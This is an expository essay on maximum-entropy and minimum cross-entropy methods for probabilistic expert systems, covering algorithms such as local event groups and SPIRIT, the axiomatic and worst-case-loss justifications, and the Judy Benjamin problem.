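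No algorithm is likely to avoid this growth for every rule set. Rules of strength 1 can express any set of logical constraints of the form "at least one of X, Y and Z is true", which is written as P(Z|¬X & ¬Y) = 1. Deciding whether any distribution satisfies such rules is as hard as deciding whether all the constraints can be true together, a standard NP-complete problem. Finding the range of answers that the rules allow, instead of a single answer, is also hard. *Probabilistic Deduction with Conditional Constraints over Basic Events* (1999), by Lukasiewicz, proves that finding the exact range is NP-hard even if every condition and conclusion is a single basic event.

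Computing probabilities under maximum entropy can also be hard, even when the multipliers are trivial. If there are no rules, p₀ is uniform, and the probability of a logical statement is the number of atoms that make it true, divided by 2^n. Counting those atoms for a complicated statement is a classic hard problem. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation* (2018) proves that such queries are #P-hard (as hard as the counting versions of NP problems) under maximum entropy, even if the constraints are linear in the probabilities of single propositions. Maung and Paris (1990), in *A note on the infeasibility of some inference processes*, reached a similarly discouraging conclusion about a wide class of methods for uncertain reasoning, assuming the usual conjectures about computational complexity.

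These are worst-case results, however. An expert's rules usually connect each proposition to only a few others, which reduces the computation needed.

### Splitting the variables into groups

Suppose twenty propositions form a chain, with a rule linking each to the next. The full joint distribution has 1,048,576 atoms. By the graph theorem, the propositions before any point in the chain are independent of those after it, given the proposition at that point. We therefore need to store only a table of four numbers for each of the 19 neighbouring pairs, 76 numbers in all. The joint distribution is the product of these tables divided by the probabilities of the propositions that two tables share.

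Lemmer and Barth (1982) built their method on such tables in *Efficient Minimum Information Updating for Bayesian Inferencing in Expert Systems*. They called each set of related propositions a local event group, and argued that experts already think in such groups, judging a hypothesis by a few intermediate findings rather than by every observation at once. Their example has eleven propositions in three overlapping groups of four, seven and five. The tables hold 16 + 128 + 32 = 176 numbers, instead of the 2,048 in a single table for all eleven propositions.

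Two observations from the case data, now certain, update the first group by conditioning. This changes the probabilities of E₁ and E₂, the two base events that the first group shares with the second, but usually leaves the events uncertain, so conditioning cannot update the second group. Lemmer and Barth instead apply Jeffrey's rule to the second group's table, with the four combinations of E₁ and E₂ as the alternatives. The second table then updates the third in the same way.

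The alternatives in Lemmer and Barth's rule are combinations of both events, whereas an earlier rule by Kurt Konolige passed on only the separate probabilities of E₁ and E₂ and multiplied them. Suppose the observations give two rival explanations a probability of 0.5 each and rule out both being true together. Konolige's rule would still give that combination a probability of 0.25, while Lemmer and Barth's rule gives it zero with the same amount of computation.

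One sweep through the groups is exact if the new facts all fall within one group. If several groups receive uncertain facts, later sweeps disturb the values set by earlier ones, so the program has to repeat the sweeps. Wen did this for causal networks, in which each variable forms a group with its direct causes, and estimated the storage at less than k × 2^n numbers for k groups of at most n variables. In one of his examples, metastatic cancer has a prior probability of 0.2 and can lead, through two intermediate conditions, to coma and headache. If coma becomes 75% likely and headache 10% likely, one sweep raises the probability of cancer to 0.3361, against an exact value of 0.3360. Wen also let the user set a tolerance for each fact, small for facts that must hold at the end and large for those that later evidence may override. That is practical, but with a large tolerance the answer can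 depend on the order of the steps.

Wen's program was mainly for revising a prior, but the same alternation can build one. *Directed Cycles in Belief Networks* (1989) alternates between applying Jeffrey's rule to the stated probabilities and applying the conditional step to the rules. It reports a good approximation to the maximum-entropy distribution, though a coarse one after one cycle.

### When the groups form a ring

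Passing updates from table to table works if the groups are arranged like a tree. A simple test repeatedly deletes any variable that occurs in only one group and any group that lies inside another. If everything disappears, the arrangement is tree-like, or acyclic. *Optimal Decomposition of Belief Networks* (1990) explains that many problems that are NP-complete in general have efficient algorithms on acyclic arrangements.

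Goldman gives an example with the groups AB, ACD, DE and AEF. The test removes the variables B, C and F because each occurs in only one group. Only A is then left of the group AB, so that group is removed too. The remaining groups, AD, DE and AE, form a ring that the test cannot reduce further. Adding the group ADE, which contains all three, makes the test succeed.

The total weight of all the atoms in this example is a sum of 64 products, which takes 193 multiplications if done naively. Cheeseman's rearrangement reduces this to 21 by moving each sum as far inwards as possible. For example, it first sums C out of the only factor that contains it. Summing out D then requires a table over A, D and E, which is the group that the ring lacked.

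Goldman and Rivest (1986), in *A Non-Iterative Maximum Entropy Algorithm*, drew a more radical conclusion. If the constraints are complete tables for each group and the groups are acyclic, no loop is needed. With the group ADE added, the maximum-entropy distribution is

P(AB) × P(ACD) × P(ADE) × P(AEF) / (P(A) × P(AD) × P(AE)),

where AB stands for a combination of values of A and B, and so on. So they proposed adding constraints to make the problem easier.

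However, someone has to supply the table for ADE. Goldman and Rivest wanted to build it by counting raw data, which requires planning the groups before tabulating the data, and the tables for the new groups may have too many entries to estimate from them. Goldman considers 100,000 observations enough for a table of about a thousand entries but not for one of a million. The new table also adds information that the original constraints lacked, so the resulting distribution differs from the one they define, and is better if the data are good. An expert who has only rules has no such table and must use the loop instead.

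For rules, then, the larger groups serve only as storage. The loop runs as before, but each step updates the group that contains the rule and passes the change on to neighbouring groups. The memory and computation needed depend on the largest group. A ring of twenty propositions can be covered by 18 groups of three, which takes 144 numbers. If all twenty propositions are linked, they need a single group of twenty, so grouping saves nothing. Goldman notes that choosing the best groups closely resembles an NP-complete problem about sparse matrices, so programs rely on rules of thumb, such as starting with the variable that has the fewest neighbours.

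### SPIRIT

SPIRIT, an expert-system program by Rödder and Meyer, combines these steps. The user declares the variables and enters the rules. The program then groups the variables in each rule, enlarges the groups until they form a tree, and runs the rule-by-rule loop on the tables. The user never has to specify which variables are independent, which they would have to do in a Bayesian network by drawing the arrows.

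Rödder and Xu describe its use as three steps: knowledge acquisition (stage one), evidence processing (stage two), and response, which is whatever probability the user asks for under p₁.

In one of Rödder and Meyer's examples, set in a chest clinic, the user supposes with probability 0.9 that a patient has bronchitis or lung cancer, and asks whether the patient smokes. They call this "virtual evidence", but the program solves for a distribution in which the probability of bronchitis or lung cancer is 0.9, which follows Jeffrey's interpretation of the number rather than Pearl's.

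Most of the computing time goes into stage one. On a standard 1996 PC, SPIRIT took about 50 seconds to learn its version of the "blue baby" network, while queries with uncertain evidence took seconds. A larger application, BAGANG, covered diagnosis in Chinese medicine with 200 rules and 50 variables, far too many variables to list every atom. SPIRIT can also blend observed frequencies into its tables, replacing each entry with (1 − α) times the old probability plus α times the frequency, and then calculate new rule strengths from the result. The user chooses α and so decides how much the data count relative to the expert.

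Lukasiewicz cites another system of this kind, PIT, and its medical application LEXMED. In *Probabilistic Inferences Under Maximum Entropy for Description Logics*, Wilhelm (2024) still names SPIRIT as the example of a useful implementation for rules about propositions.

### Rules from experts who disagree

If the rules are inconsistent, the loop does not converge. Rödder and Xu address this by attaching a proposition W_k, a "world", to each body of expertise and adding it to the condition of every rule from that source. P(C|A) = 0.9 becomes P(C|A & W₁) = 0.9, which applies only if the first body of expertise is right. The enlarged rules can never be outright inconsistent, because the program can always assign probability zero to a world that causes a conflict.

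To prevent that, the method sets the probability that all the worlds are true, given that at least one is, to the highest value for which a solution exists. It then conditions on all the worlds being true, calculates the probability of each original rule, and reruns stage one with these probabilities as the revised rule strengths.

Rödder and Xu tried this on 37 rules about fever and the "eight guide principles" of Chinese medicine. The highest workable value was 0.95, which they take as a sign of only mild contradiction, and 10 of the 37 strengths had to change. The largest change was from 0.80 to 0.73. Two others rose from 0.99 to 1.00 after rounding, which is worth checking because a strength of exactly 1 permanently rules out exceptions.

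Kern-Isberner and Rödder later found a flaw in the basic device of attaching worlds. If one expert gives a proposition a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.8, attaching a world to each produces 0.66, which is lower than either, because some atoms belong to neither world and in those the proposition has probability 0.5. Conditioning on both worlds produces 0.83, which is higher than either. Even if both experts give 0.7, the two calculations produce 0.63 and 0.76.

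They correct this by requiring that exactly one world be true. The combined probability is then 0.747, and if both experts say 0.7, it is 0.7. The value 0.747 is slightly below the midpoint of 0.75 because maximum entropy gives the worlds unequal weight. By the counting formula for a single rule, the first expert's world has weight e^H(0.7) = 1.84 and the second's has e^H(0.8) = 1.65, so the first gets 53% of the total. The less definite opinion gets more weight, whoever holds it. Few people would choose to weigh experts this way, though the effect is small here. A user who knows which expert is better can enter the probabilities of the worlds directly.

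*Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson, Halpern and De Sa, 2023) presents a more recent approach. These graphs can contain inconsistent beliefs and provide a measure of how inconsistent they are. In many cases, general-purpose convex optimisation solvers can find the distribution that a graph specifies, and the computation required grows much as it does for the ordinary graphical models that these graphs generalise.

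### Rules about many individuals

Much of the work since SPIRIT concerns rules with variables, such as "birds fly with probability 0.9", applied to a set of named individuals. Such a rule could describe each bird, a typical bird or birds on average. Wilhelm uses an averaging reading called the aggregating semantics. It adds up, over all individuals, the probability that the individual is a bird and flies, divides by the sum of the probabilities that the individual is a bird, and requires the result to be 0.9. The equation is still linear, so a consistent set of such rules still has exactly one maximum-entropy distribution.

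With 100 individuals and two properties, the number of atoms grows to 4^100, or about 10^60. But an atom's probability depends only on how many individuals fulfil the rule and how many violate it, and there are 5,151 such pairs of numbers. A program can therefore count the atoms for each pair and work with the counts. Wilhelm's "typed model counting" does this systematically for complicated rules, and his "condensed iterative scaling" finds the multipliers from the counts.

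The goal is domain-lifted inference, in which the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of individuals, though it may still grow exponentially with the number of properties. Wilhelm, Kern-Isberner and colleagues pursued this in *Counting Strategies for the Probabilistic Description Logic ALCME* (2019) for a description logic, a restricted language for classes of things and the relations between them. *Maximum Entropy Reasoning via Model Counting in (Description) Logics that Count* (2025) extends domain-lifted inference to two languages that can also express numbers, as in "has at least three children".

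Other current methods avoid the search for multipliers. Markov logic networks, which *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* describes as the first-order version of the same product form, take the weights as input, so the user states how strongly a formula counts rather than how probable it is. This works better for weights learned from data than for an expert's estimate of "40%". *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) replaces the single distribution with bounds on what the stated expectations allow, which it computes in polynomial time for a restricted language. A small set of medical rules needs none of these methods, and the loop from the start of this section fits in a few lines of code.

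## Arguments from information, consistency and worst-case loss

Infinitely many distributions usually satisfy an expert's rules, so choosing the one with the greatest entropy needs a justification, as does updating it by minimizing cross-entropy. Defenders argue that these choices add the least information, that no other method meets certain consistency requirements, and that they give the best guarantee against large errors. Other arguments, based on counting frequencies, mainly concern how the procedure relates to Bayesian conditioning.

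### Least added information

Hunter gives the usual argument from information in *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference*. The prior must contain at least as much information as the rules, because it satisfies them. A reasoner who wants to avoid bias should add as little information as possible beyond the rules. Exactly one of the permitted distributions contains the least information, the one with the greatest entropy. *Why maximize entropy?* compares this approach to Occam's razor, because we draw only the conclusions that the constraints require. In *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Shore and Johnson (1978) quote Jaynes's description of the result as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". They also quote Beneš, who used the method and called it "a reasonable and systematic way of throwing up our hands".

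The argument works only if the mathematical quantity measures information in the ordinary sense, and two information theorists denied that it does. Richard Hamming asked which book, of a given size and typeface, contains the most information. By the mathematical definition, it is a book of uniformly random letters, because each letter is as unpredictable as possible. Norman Abramson said that Claude Shannon's 1948 theory deals with the symbols that carry information, not with information itself.

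Hunter replies that Hamming's example confuses two subjects that a book can inform us about. The random book contains a great deal of information about its own letters and none about anything else. If B stands for the letters and W for the state of the world, the information that B gives about W is

I(W; B) = H(W) − H(W|B),

the uncertainty about the world before reading minus the average uncertainty afterwards. Suppose a laboratory slip reads "positive" or "negative" equally often. Reading it always yields log 2, or 0.693, about the slip. If half the patients have the disease and the test is always right, reading the slip also yields 0.693 about the disease. If someone filled in the slip by tossing a coin, it yields nothing about the disease. The definition of information is the same in both cases.

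This answers Hamming, and it suits an expert system well, because the atoms describe the patient and not the words of a report. But the argument still has a gap, because additivity justifies −log P(x) as the information in one event, while averaging it over all events is a separate choice. We could instead average the probabilities and then take the logarithm, which gives −log Σ q². This quantity also adds up over independent systems and is greatest for the uniform distribution. For the rule P(C|A) = 0.9, maximising it gives P(A) = 0.379, whereas maximising entropy gives 0.409. The everyday idea of information gives little reason to prefer one average over the other.

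Entropy also does not depend on what the information is for. Uncertainty about whether a patient is left-handed counts as much as uncertainty about whether the patient is having a heart attack. Williamson and Landes (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, state this attitude as a norm that beliefs should be probabilities, should fit the evidence about physical probabilities, and should otherwise equivocate between the basic propositions we can express. Someone who accepts this norm still has to justify entropy as the right measure of equivocation.

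For the second stage, Shore relies on the Pythagorean identity that Csiszar used. If the case data are linear equations that the true distribution satisfies, the update brings the program's distribution closer to the true one by exactly D(p₁, p₀), the cross-entropy of the update. Shore interprets this quantity as the information that the case data add to the prior. The argument assumes that cross-entropy is the right measure of closeness to the truth, so it can't by itself persuade someone who prefers another measure.

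### Four requirements on an update

In a report that appeared as a journal article in 1980, Shore and Johnson listed the properties that a method of taking new information into account should have. Earlier writers had listed the properties that a measure of information should have, but Shore and Johnson did not mention such measures in their axioms. Their guiding principle was that if a problem can be solved in more than one way, the answers should agree.

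They write p∘I for the distribution obtained by updating the prior p on the information I, where I is any closed, convex set of permitted distributions. They give a parallel set of axioms for the case without a prior, in which ∘I is the distribution chosen from I alone. The axioms without a prior therefore apply to stage one, and those with a prior apply to stage two.

| Axiom | Stage two | Stage one |
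|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | p∘I is a single distribution | ∘I is a single distribution |
| Invariance | (Γp)∘(ΓI) = Γ(p∘I) for any change of coordinates Γ | ∘(πI) = π(∘I) for any reordering π of the atoms |
| System independence | (p₁p₂)∘(I₁ & I₂) = (p₁∘I₁)(p₂∘I₂) | ∘(I₁ & I₂) = (∘I₁)(∘I₂) |
| Subset independence | [p∘(I & M)] given Sᵢ = (p given Sᵢ)∘Iᵢ | [∘(I & M)] given Sᵢ = ∘Iᵢ |

Here p₁ and p₂ are separate priors for two systems, not the report's p₀ and its revision. Invariance means that relabelling the atoms before an update gives the same result as relabelling them afterwards. In stage one, if there are no rules, exchanging any two atoms leaves the information unchanged. By invariance and uniqueness, the exchange must also leave the answer unchanged, so the answer must be the uniform distribution. Invariance does not cover splitting one atom into several, so it doesn't prevent stage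 one's dependence on vocabulary.

The system independence axiom concerns two separate subjects, such as a patient's hearing and ankle. If I₁ is only about hearing, I₂ is only about the ankle, and the prior treats them as independent, then updating on both must give the product of the distributions obtained by updating on each separately. Stage one has no prior, and the axiom makes the two subjects independent because no rule connects them.

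Subset independence concerns mutually exclusive groups, such as men and women. Each Iᵢ is information about the probabilities within one group Sᵢ, I is all of that information together, and M gives the share of each group. The axiom requires the probabilities among women to be the same whether we study women alone or the whole population. If the only information is the groups' shares, the probabilities within each group must stay the same, and the axiom amounts to Jeffrey's rule.

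All four axioms describe a single update. They don't determine whether the case data should replace the rules or be added to them, so they support each stage of the two-stage procedure but not the division into two stages.

### From the axioms to the logarithm

Shore and Johnson assume that the method minimises some well-behaved function H(q, p) of the new and the old distribution. They show that the axioms leave only one choice of H, apart from functions that always have the same minimum.

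By subset independence, the answer within one group of atoms can't depend on the numbers outside it. Together with the freedom to relabel atoms, this forces H to be equivalent to a sum with one term per atom, Σ f(q, p). For continuous quantities, stretching a coordinate multiplies the old and new densities by the same factor. By invariance, only their ratio can matter, so each term must have the form q × h(q/p).

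System independence determines h. Let r be the ratio of an atom's new probability to its old one, and let u(r) be the derivative of r × h(r). Take two systems with one constraint each. Setting derivatives to zero, as in stage one, shows that u(r) for a joint atom is the sum of a term that depends only on the state x₁ of one system and a term that depends only on the state x₂ of the other:

u(r₁₂) = F(x₁) + G(x₂).

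The axiom requires the joint ratio r₁₂ to equal r₁ × r₂. So u must turn products into sums, which only a logarithm can do, up to a constant factor and an added constant. Integrating gives h(r) = A log r, plus terms that don't affect the minimum, so H is cross-entropy. The proof for stage one follows the same steps without the prior and ends with −Σ q log q.

We must also check that cross-entropy satisfies the axioms, of which the interesting one is system independence. If a joint distribution q has separate distributions q₁ and q₂, its cross-entropy relative to an independent prior exceeds that of the product q₁q₂ by D(q, q₁q₂), which is positive unless q is the product. Any correlation that the facts don't require therefore makes the cross-entropy larger.

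Requirements on the measure of information would not have been enough to single out cross-entropy. Johnson had shown that, among measures with terms of the form q × h(q/p), additivity over independent systems also allows the reversed version, Σ p log(p/q), and any positive mixture of the two. But minimising reversed cross-entropy can create correlations between independent systems.

### A coin that is not from the mint

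Hunter doubted that subset independence holds in general and borrowed a counterexample from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose we learn that the physical probability of heads on a coin's next toss is 2/3. We then have reason to believe that the coin did not come from the US mint, and we would still believe this if the toss landed heads. But subset independence requires the probability that the coin came from the mint, given heads, to be the same as before we learned the physical probability.

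An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 99% of coins are fair ones from the mint and the rest are trick coins that land heads two times in three. Before any news, the probability that the coin came from the mint is 0.987 given heads and 0.993 given tails. If a program enters the news as "the probability of heads is now 2/3", Jeffrey's rule keeps both conditional probabilities, so the program still assigns a probability of 0.989 to the coin having come from the mint, even though no mint coin has the stated bias.

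Hunter's other case concerns personal probabilities. You must choose between two doors, one hiding a princess and the other a tiger. Growling raises your probability that the tiger is behind door 1 from 0.5 to 0.8. You are now less likely to choose door 1, even supposing the tiger is there, because your choice depends on what you believe and not on where the tiger is.

Hunter thought that a supporter of the method could answer these cases but did not give the answer. The natural one is that the news contains more information than the constraint. "This coin has a bias of 2/3" is a fact about the coin, so it should be a proposition on which the program can condition. Conditioning on it gives the mint a probability of zero, as it should. Similarly, a confused patient's uncertain answer may itself be evidence of illness, apart from what it indicates about the symptom. A program that records only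 "80% sure of the symptom" loses that evidence. This answer saves the axiom by restricting it to news that bears only on the shares of the groups, and whoever enters the data must judge when that is so.

Hunter concluded that an axiomatic proof is only as convincing as its axioms, and that the argument from information was better. Anyone who accepts that argument also has a reason to accept the subset independence axiom, since minimising cross-entropy satisfies it. But using the axiom to support the method would then be circular.

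### Whether silence about a connection means independence

System independence has provoked a longer dispute. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argues that the uniqueness proofs either contain flaws or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He exhibits a wider class of methods that satisfy what he considers the reasonable part of the requirements. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, state the result as a theorem. On their reading of the axioms, one may maximise

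U_s(q) = (Σ q^s)^(1/(1−s))

for any positive number s. Each U_s counts possibilities, in that a uniform distribution over N atoms gives N whatever s is. As s approaches 1, U_s becomes e^H, and maximising it is the same as maximising entropy. At s = 2 it is 1/Σ q², so maximising it makes the sum of squares as small as possible.

The members of the family differ in how they fill in unspecified connections between events. Suppose an expert says only that P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.9. The table shows the distribution chosen at s = 1, at s = 2, and in the limit as s approaches 0, where the method minimises the reversed cross-entropy from the uniform distribution.

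| Method | A & B | A & ¬B | ¬A & B | ¬A & ¬B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s → 0 (reversed cross-entropy) | 0.834 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| s = 1 (entropy) | 0.810 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| s = 2 (sum of squares) | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

Maximizing entropy makes A and B independent. The method with s → 0 makes them tend to occur together, and with s = 2 they tend to exclude each other. At s = 2, a patient with neither A nor B becomes impossible, although the expert never ruled out such a patient, and stage two could never reverse that.

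Jizba and Korbel object that having no information about an interaction is different from having information that there is none. In their view, Shore and Johnson's proof goes beyond the axiom when it writes the joint answer as a product. The objection is fair if we take the axiom's informal wording, which says only that it should not matter whether we treat independent systems separately or together. But the formal axiom in the 1978 report explicitly contains the product, and Shore and Johnson expected it to hold whether or not the two systems are really independent. The proof is sound for that axiom, but whether the axiom should count as a requirement of consistency remains open.

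Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, reviews the debate, in which he has taken part. Steve Pressé and colleagues argued that other entropies introduce biases that the data don't warrant, and Constantino Tsallis replied that requiring the joint answer to be a product may not suit strongly correlated systems. *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) made the same objection to Rényi entropy, which is the logarithm of U_s, and *Comment on “Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data”* (2019) disputed it. Korbel concludes that the product is appropriate if independence is part of the information supplied, but that separate constraints on each system are not enough to infer independence. He takes the weaker requirement to be that the joint answer should give the same probabilities for each system as treating that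 system alone.

Even this weaker requirement excludes some members of the family. Suppose a symptom has severity 0, 1 or 2 with an average of 1.4, and an unrelated proposition has probability 0.9. The table gives the probability of each severity.

| Method | Severity alone | Severity with the unrelated proposition |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.154, 0.292, 0.554 | 0.154, 0.292, 0.554 |
| s = 2 | 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 | 0.150, 0.300, 0.550 |

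At s = 2, the unrelated proposition changes the severity because the constraint that no probability may be negative takes effect. All members of the family do give matching answers if the program is given the systems' independence as a fact and considers only product distributions, because U_s for a product is the product of the separate values. This is a much weaker test than the one in the 1978 report.

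*Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) advises practitioners to use the wider family instead of Shannon's form for strongly correlated systems. The structure of a system may give physicists grounds for choosing a particular value of s. An expert who suspects that two symptoms are connected usually has no such grounds, yet the choice of s determines even whether the connection is positive or negative, as the table for A and B shows. It would be simpler for the expert to add a rule about the connection.

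Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, defends the product on different grounds. He treats it as a specification for a tool and grants that consistency does not require it. In his view, beliefs should change only as far as new information requires, so if the prior makes two systems independent and the new information contains nothing about a connection between them, they should stay independent. Caticha accepts the risk that the systems are in fact correlated, because science would be impossible if we could not study one part of the world without the rest.

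This seems to be the best defence of the axiom, but it is stronger for stage two than for stage one. Caticha's criterion applies when the evidence behind the prior has led someone to believe in independence. Stage one starts from the uniform distribution, in which all propositions are independent although no evidence supports that. If an expert leaves out a rule for lack of time, the omission is not evidence of independence.

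### Principles for a reasoner

Paris and the mathematician Alena Vencovská derived the same method from principles of common sense. In *A note on the inevitability of maximum entropy* (1990), they ask which of these principles should bind anyone who has to turn linear constraints on beliefs into definite probabilities. Unlike Shore and Johnson, they don't assume that the reasoner maximises or minimises anything. This makes their result more persuasive, because that assumption excludes many conceivable methods from the start, such as taking the centre of the permitted set.

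Several principles in this line of work are hard to reject. Two sets of rules that permit the same distributions should give the same answer. Renaming the atoms should make no difference. If the program calculates P(C|A & B) as 0.58 and the expert then enters that value as a rule, no other probability should change. Information about an unrelated subject should not change the answer either, as with left-handedness in stage one.

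Other requirements correspond closely to the disputed axioms. One, much like subset independence, requires that once P(A) is fixed, rules about what happens when A is false not affect probabilities given A. Another requires the reasoner to treat B and C as independent given A if the expert gives only P(A), P(B|A) and P(C|A). Someone who objects to assuming independence just because the expert mentions no dependence will object to this too.

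The principle about unrelated information requires only that news about one subject should not change beliefs about an unrelated one, whether or not the two are independent. The method with s = 2 violates this principle in the severity example, so a critic of default independence still has a reason to reject that method. Later work in the same tradition condenses the whole list of principles into the slogan that essentially similar problems should have essentially similar solutions. The slogan is attractive, but the main difficulty is saying which problems count as similar. Vencovská and Paris (1993), in *A method for updating that justifies minimum cross entropy*, extended the programme from choosing a prior to revising it.

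### The best guarantee against a large loss

The remaining argument starts from a penalty for poor predictions rather than from principles. Suppose a program outputs a distribution q over the atoms, and we then find out which atom x is the true one. The program's loss is −log q(x), which is small if q gave x a high probability and large if it gave x a low one. This logarithmic loss is also, up to a constant factor, the length of the message needed to record x in the code best suited to q.

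Flemming Topsøe showed in 1979 that the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst expected loss. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, who note that the result had attracted little attention, give a short proof for linear equality constraints. It rests on the fact that also settled when the two procedures agree: log p₀ averages −log Z under every distribution t that satisfies the rules. Hence

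−Σ t log p₀ = log Z = H(p₀).

The expected loss of p₀ is therefore the same whichever permitted distribution is true. Now take any other announcement q. If p₀ happens to be the true distribution, the expected loss of q is

−Σ p₀ log q = H(p₀) + D(p₀, q),

which is more than H(p₀). So every other announcement has a worse worst case.

For the physician's rule P(C|A) = 0.4, we can compare p₀ with the distribution of a program that assumes the disease is rare. This program gives the atoms probabilities 0.04, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.88, which also satisfy the rule. The true distribution may be any of the three given at the start of the discussion of rules.

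| Announced distribution | Loss if the disease is rare | Loss if balanced | Loss if the disease is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.376 | 1.376 | 1.376 |
| "Rare" assumed | 0.413 | 2.498 | 3.818 |

The program that assumes the disease is rare has a much lower loss than maximum entropy if it is right, but a much higher one if it is wrong. Maximum entropy gives up the chance of a low loss in exchange for a guaranteed limit on the loss. If the expert supplies bounds instead of exact numbers, the loss of p₀ may vary across the permitted distributions, but it never exceeds H(p₀).

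The same reasoning applies to stage two if we measure loss relative to the unrevised prior's loss. The logarithm of p₁/p₀ is a constant plus one multiplier for each fact, so its average is the cross-entropy D(p₁, p₀) under every distribution that fits the case data. If the case data are correct, the update in Wise's example with two propositions raised to 0.9 therefore lowers the expected loss by 1.307, whichever permitted distribution is true, and no other announcement can guarantee a larger reduction.

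Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, and they warn that all methods of guarding against the worst case have problems of their own. In the table, for example, the guarantee protects the physician against a disease that 94% of patients have, even if no physician believes the disease is that common. A reasoner who believes it is less common ought to enter a base rate, which narrows the guarantee to a more realistic range of possibilities.

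### Other losses and other questions

The proof depends on the logarithm in the loss. Grünwald and Dawid show that, under fairly general conditions, any other loss has its own entropy, which is the lowest expected loss achievable by someone who knows the true distribution. To guard against the worst case, one finds the distribution that maximises this entropy and chooses the best action against it.

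The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, charges the sum of squared differences between the announced probabilities and the outcome. Its entropy is 1 − Σ q², so it leads to the method with s = 2. Zero–one loss charges 1 for guessing the wrong atom and nothing for guessing the right one, and its entropy is 1 minus the largest probability. For the rule P(C|A) = 0.9, the three losses select these distributions:

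| Loss | A & C | A & ¬C | ¬A & C | ¬A & ¬C | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.368 | 0.041 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.409 |
| Brier | 0.341 | 0.038 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.379 |
| Zero–one | 0.321 | 0.036 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.357 |

The differences are modest here, but in the example with P(A) = P(B) = 0.9, one atom got probability zero under the Brier score. A physician's losses don't closely resemble any of the three, since missing a dangerous infection is usually worse than treating a healthy patient.

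Even for logarithmic loss, the guarantee covers the loss on complete atoms, whereas a physician usually asks about one proposition. For the patient with two symptoms, the rules allowed any chance of disease from 0 to 1, and the maximum-entropy answer was 0.58. If nobody with both symptoms has the disease, that answer has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.87. An answer of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69 whatever the truth is. Maximum entropy does not give the best guarantee for this one question because it balances the risk across all eight atoms.

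Wise and Henrion defended their standard partly by claiming that any other method of filling the gaps incurs losses. Any other method does have a higher worst-case expected logarithmic loss over complete atoms, but it won't necessarily do worse in practice. When the disease was rare, the program that assumed a rare disease had less than a third of the loss of maximum entropy. The operators in their reactor example would want to know the probabilities of a few possible accidents, and the theorem gives no guarantee about those individual probabilities.

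## The Judy Benjamin problem: a rule that lowers the probability of its own condition

*A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) tests minimum cross-entropy updating on a concrete case adapted from the film comedy *Private Benjamin*. Private Judy Benjamin and her patrol are lost during war games. Her own Blue Army holds one half of the area and the Red Army holds the other. Each half is divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and Judy thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four quadrants. Before her radio fails, the duty officer at her headquarters tells her that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters area.

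Most people say Judy should still think the probability that she is in Red territory is 1/2, because the message seems to concern only where she would be within Red. Grove and Halpern report that the seminar and conference audiences van Fraassen informally surveyed overwhelmingly favoured this answer. Minimum cross-entropy instead gives 0.467, with 0.351 for the Red Headquarters area, 0.117 for the Red Second Company area and 0.266 for each Blue quadrant.

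Van Fraassen had earlier presented the method sympathetically. It agreed with conditioning and with Jeffrey's rule wherever they applied, so he looked for a kind of information that neither rule seemed to cover. He found the result hard to accept. If the officer's figure is 7/8, the probability of Red falls to 0.42, and it falls towards 1/3 as the figure approaches 1. The more certain Judy is that straying would have put her in the enemy's headquarters area, the safer she feels, and van Fraassen wondered whether this was wishful thinking.

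The objection applies directly to stage one. Judy starts from the uniform distribution over the four atoms of "Red" and "Headquarters", so her update is the maximum-entropy prior for the single rule P(Headquarters|Red) = 0.75, and the one-rule formula gives P(Red) = 1.755/3.755 = 0.467. Anyone who rejects this answer also has to reject how stage one handles a physician's first rule.

### Why Red becomes less likely

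Let r be the probability of Red. The total entropy is

H(r) + r × H(0.75) + (1 − r) × H(0.5).

The first term is the uncertainty about which territory Judy is in, and the other two are the uncertainty about her position within it. The 3-to-1 split within Red has an entropy of 0.562, and the even split within Blue has an entropy of 0.693, so moving probability from Red to Blue increases the sum of the other two terms. The first term peaks at r = 0.5, where a small change in r hardly reduces it. The total rises only slightly, from 1.321 at r = 0.5 to its maximum of 1.323 at r = 0.467, but the method always selects the maximum.

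*Learning From Conditionals* (Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2019) gives a formula for other starting points. Let K be the cross-entropy of the new split within Red relative to the old one. The update divides the odds of Red by e^K. Since K is never negative, a message of this form can lower the probability of its condition but never raise it, even if the new split is more even than the old one. For example, if Judy had been 90% sure of Headquarters given Red and the officer had said 50%, the probability of Red would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.375.

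Grove and Halpern point out that if Judy knows the officer will report some figure other than 1/2, but not which one, it seems that she should lower the probability of Red before hearing the report, because every possible report would lower it. No prior over the possible messages can justify an update that lowers the probability of Red whatever the officer reports.

### What if the officer were certain?

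Peter Williams, who had defended the method, replied to van Fraassen with a limiting case. If the officer says the probability is 1, he seems to be telling Judy that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Ordinary conditioning then leaves three equally likely quadrants, only one of them Red, so the probability of Red is 1/3. If this probability should change continuously with the officer's figure, it must start to fall before the figure reaches 1. Van Fraassen thought this might begin to justify the method.

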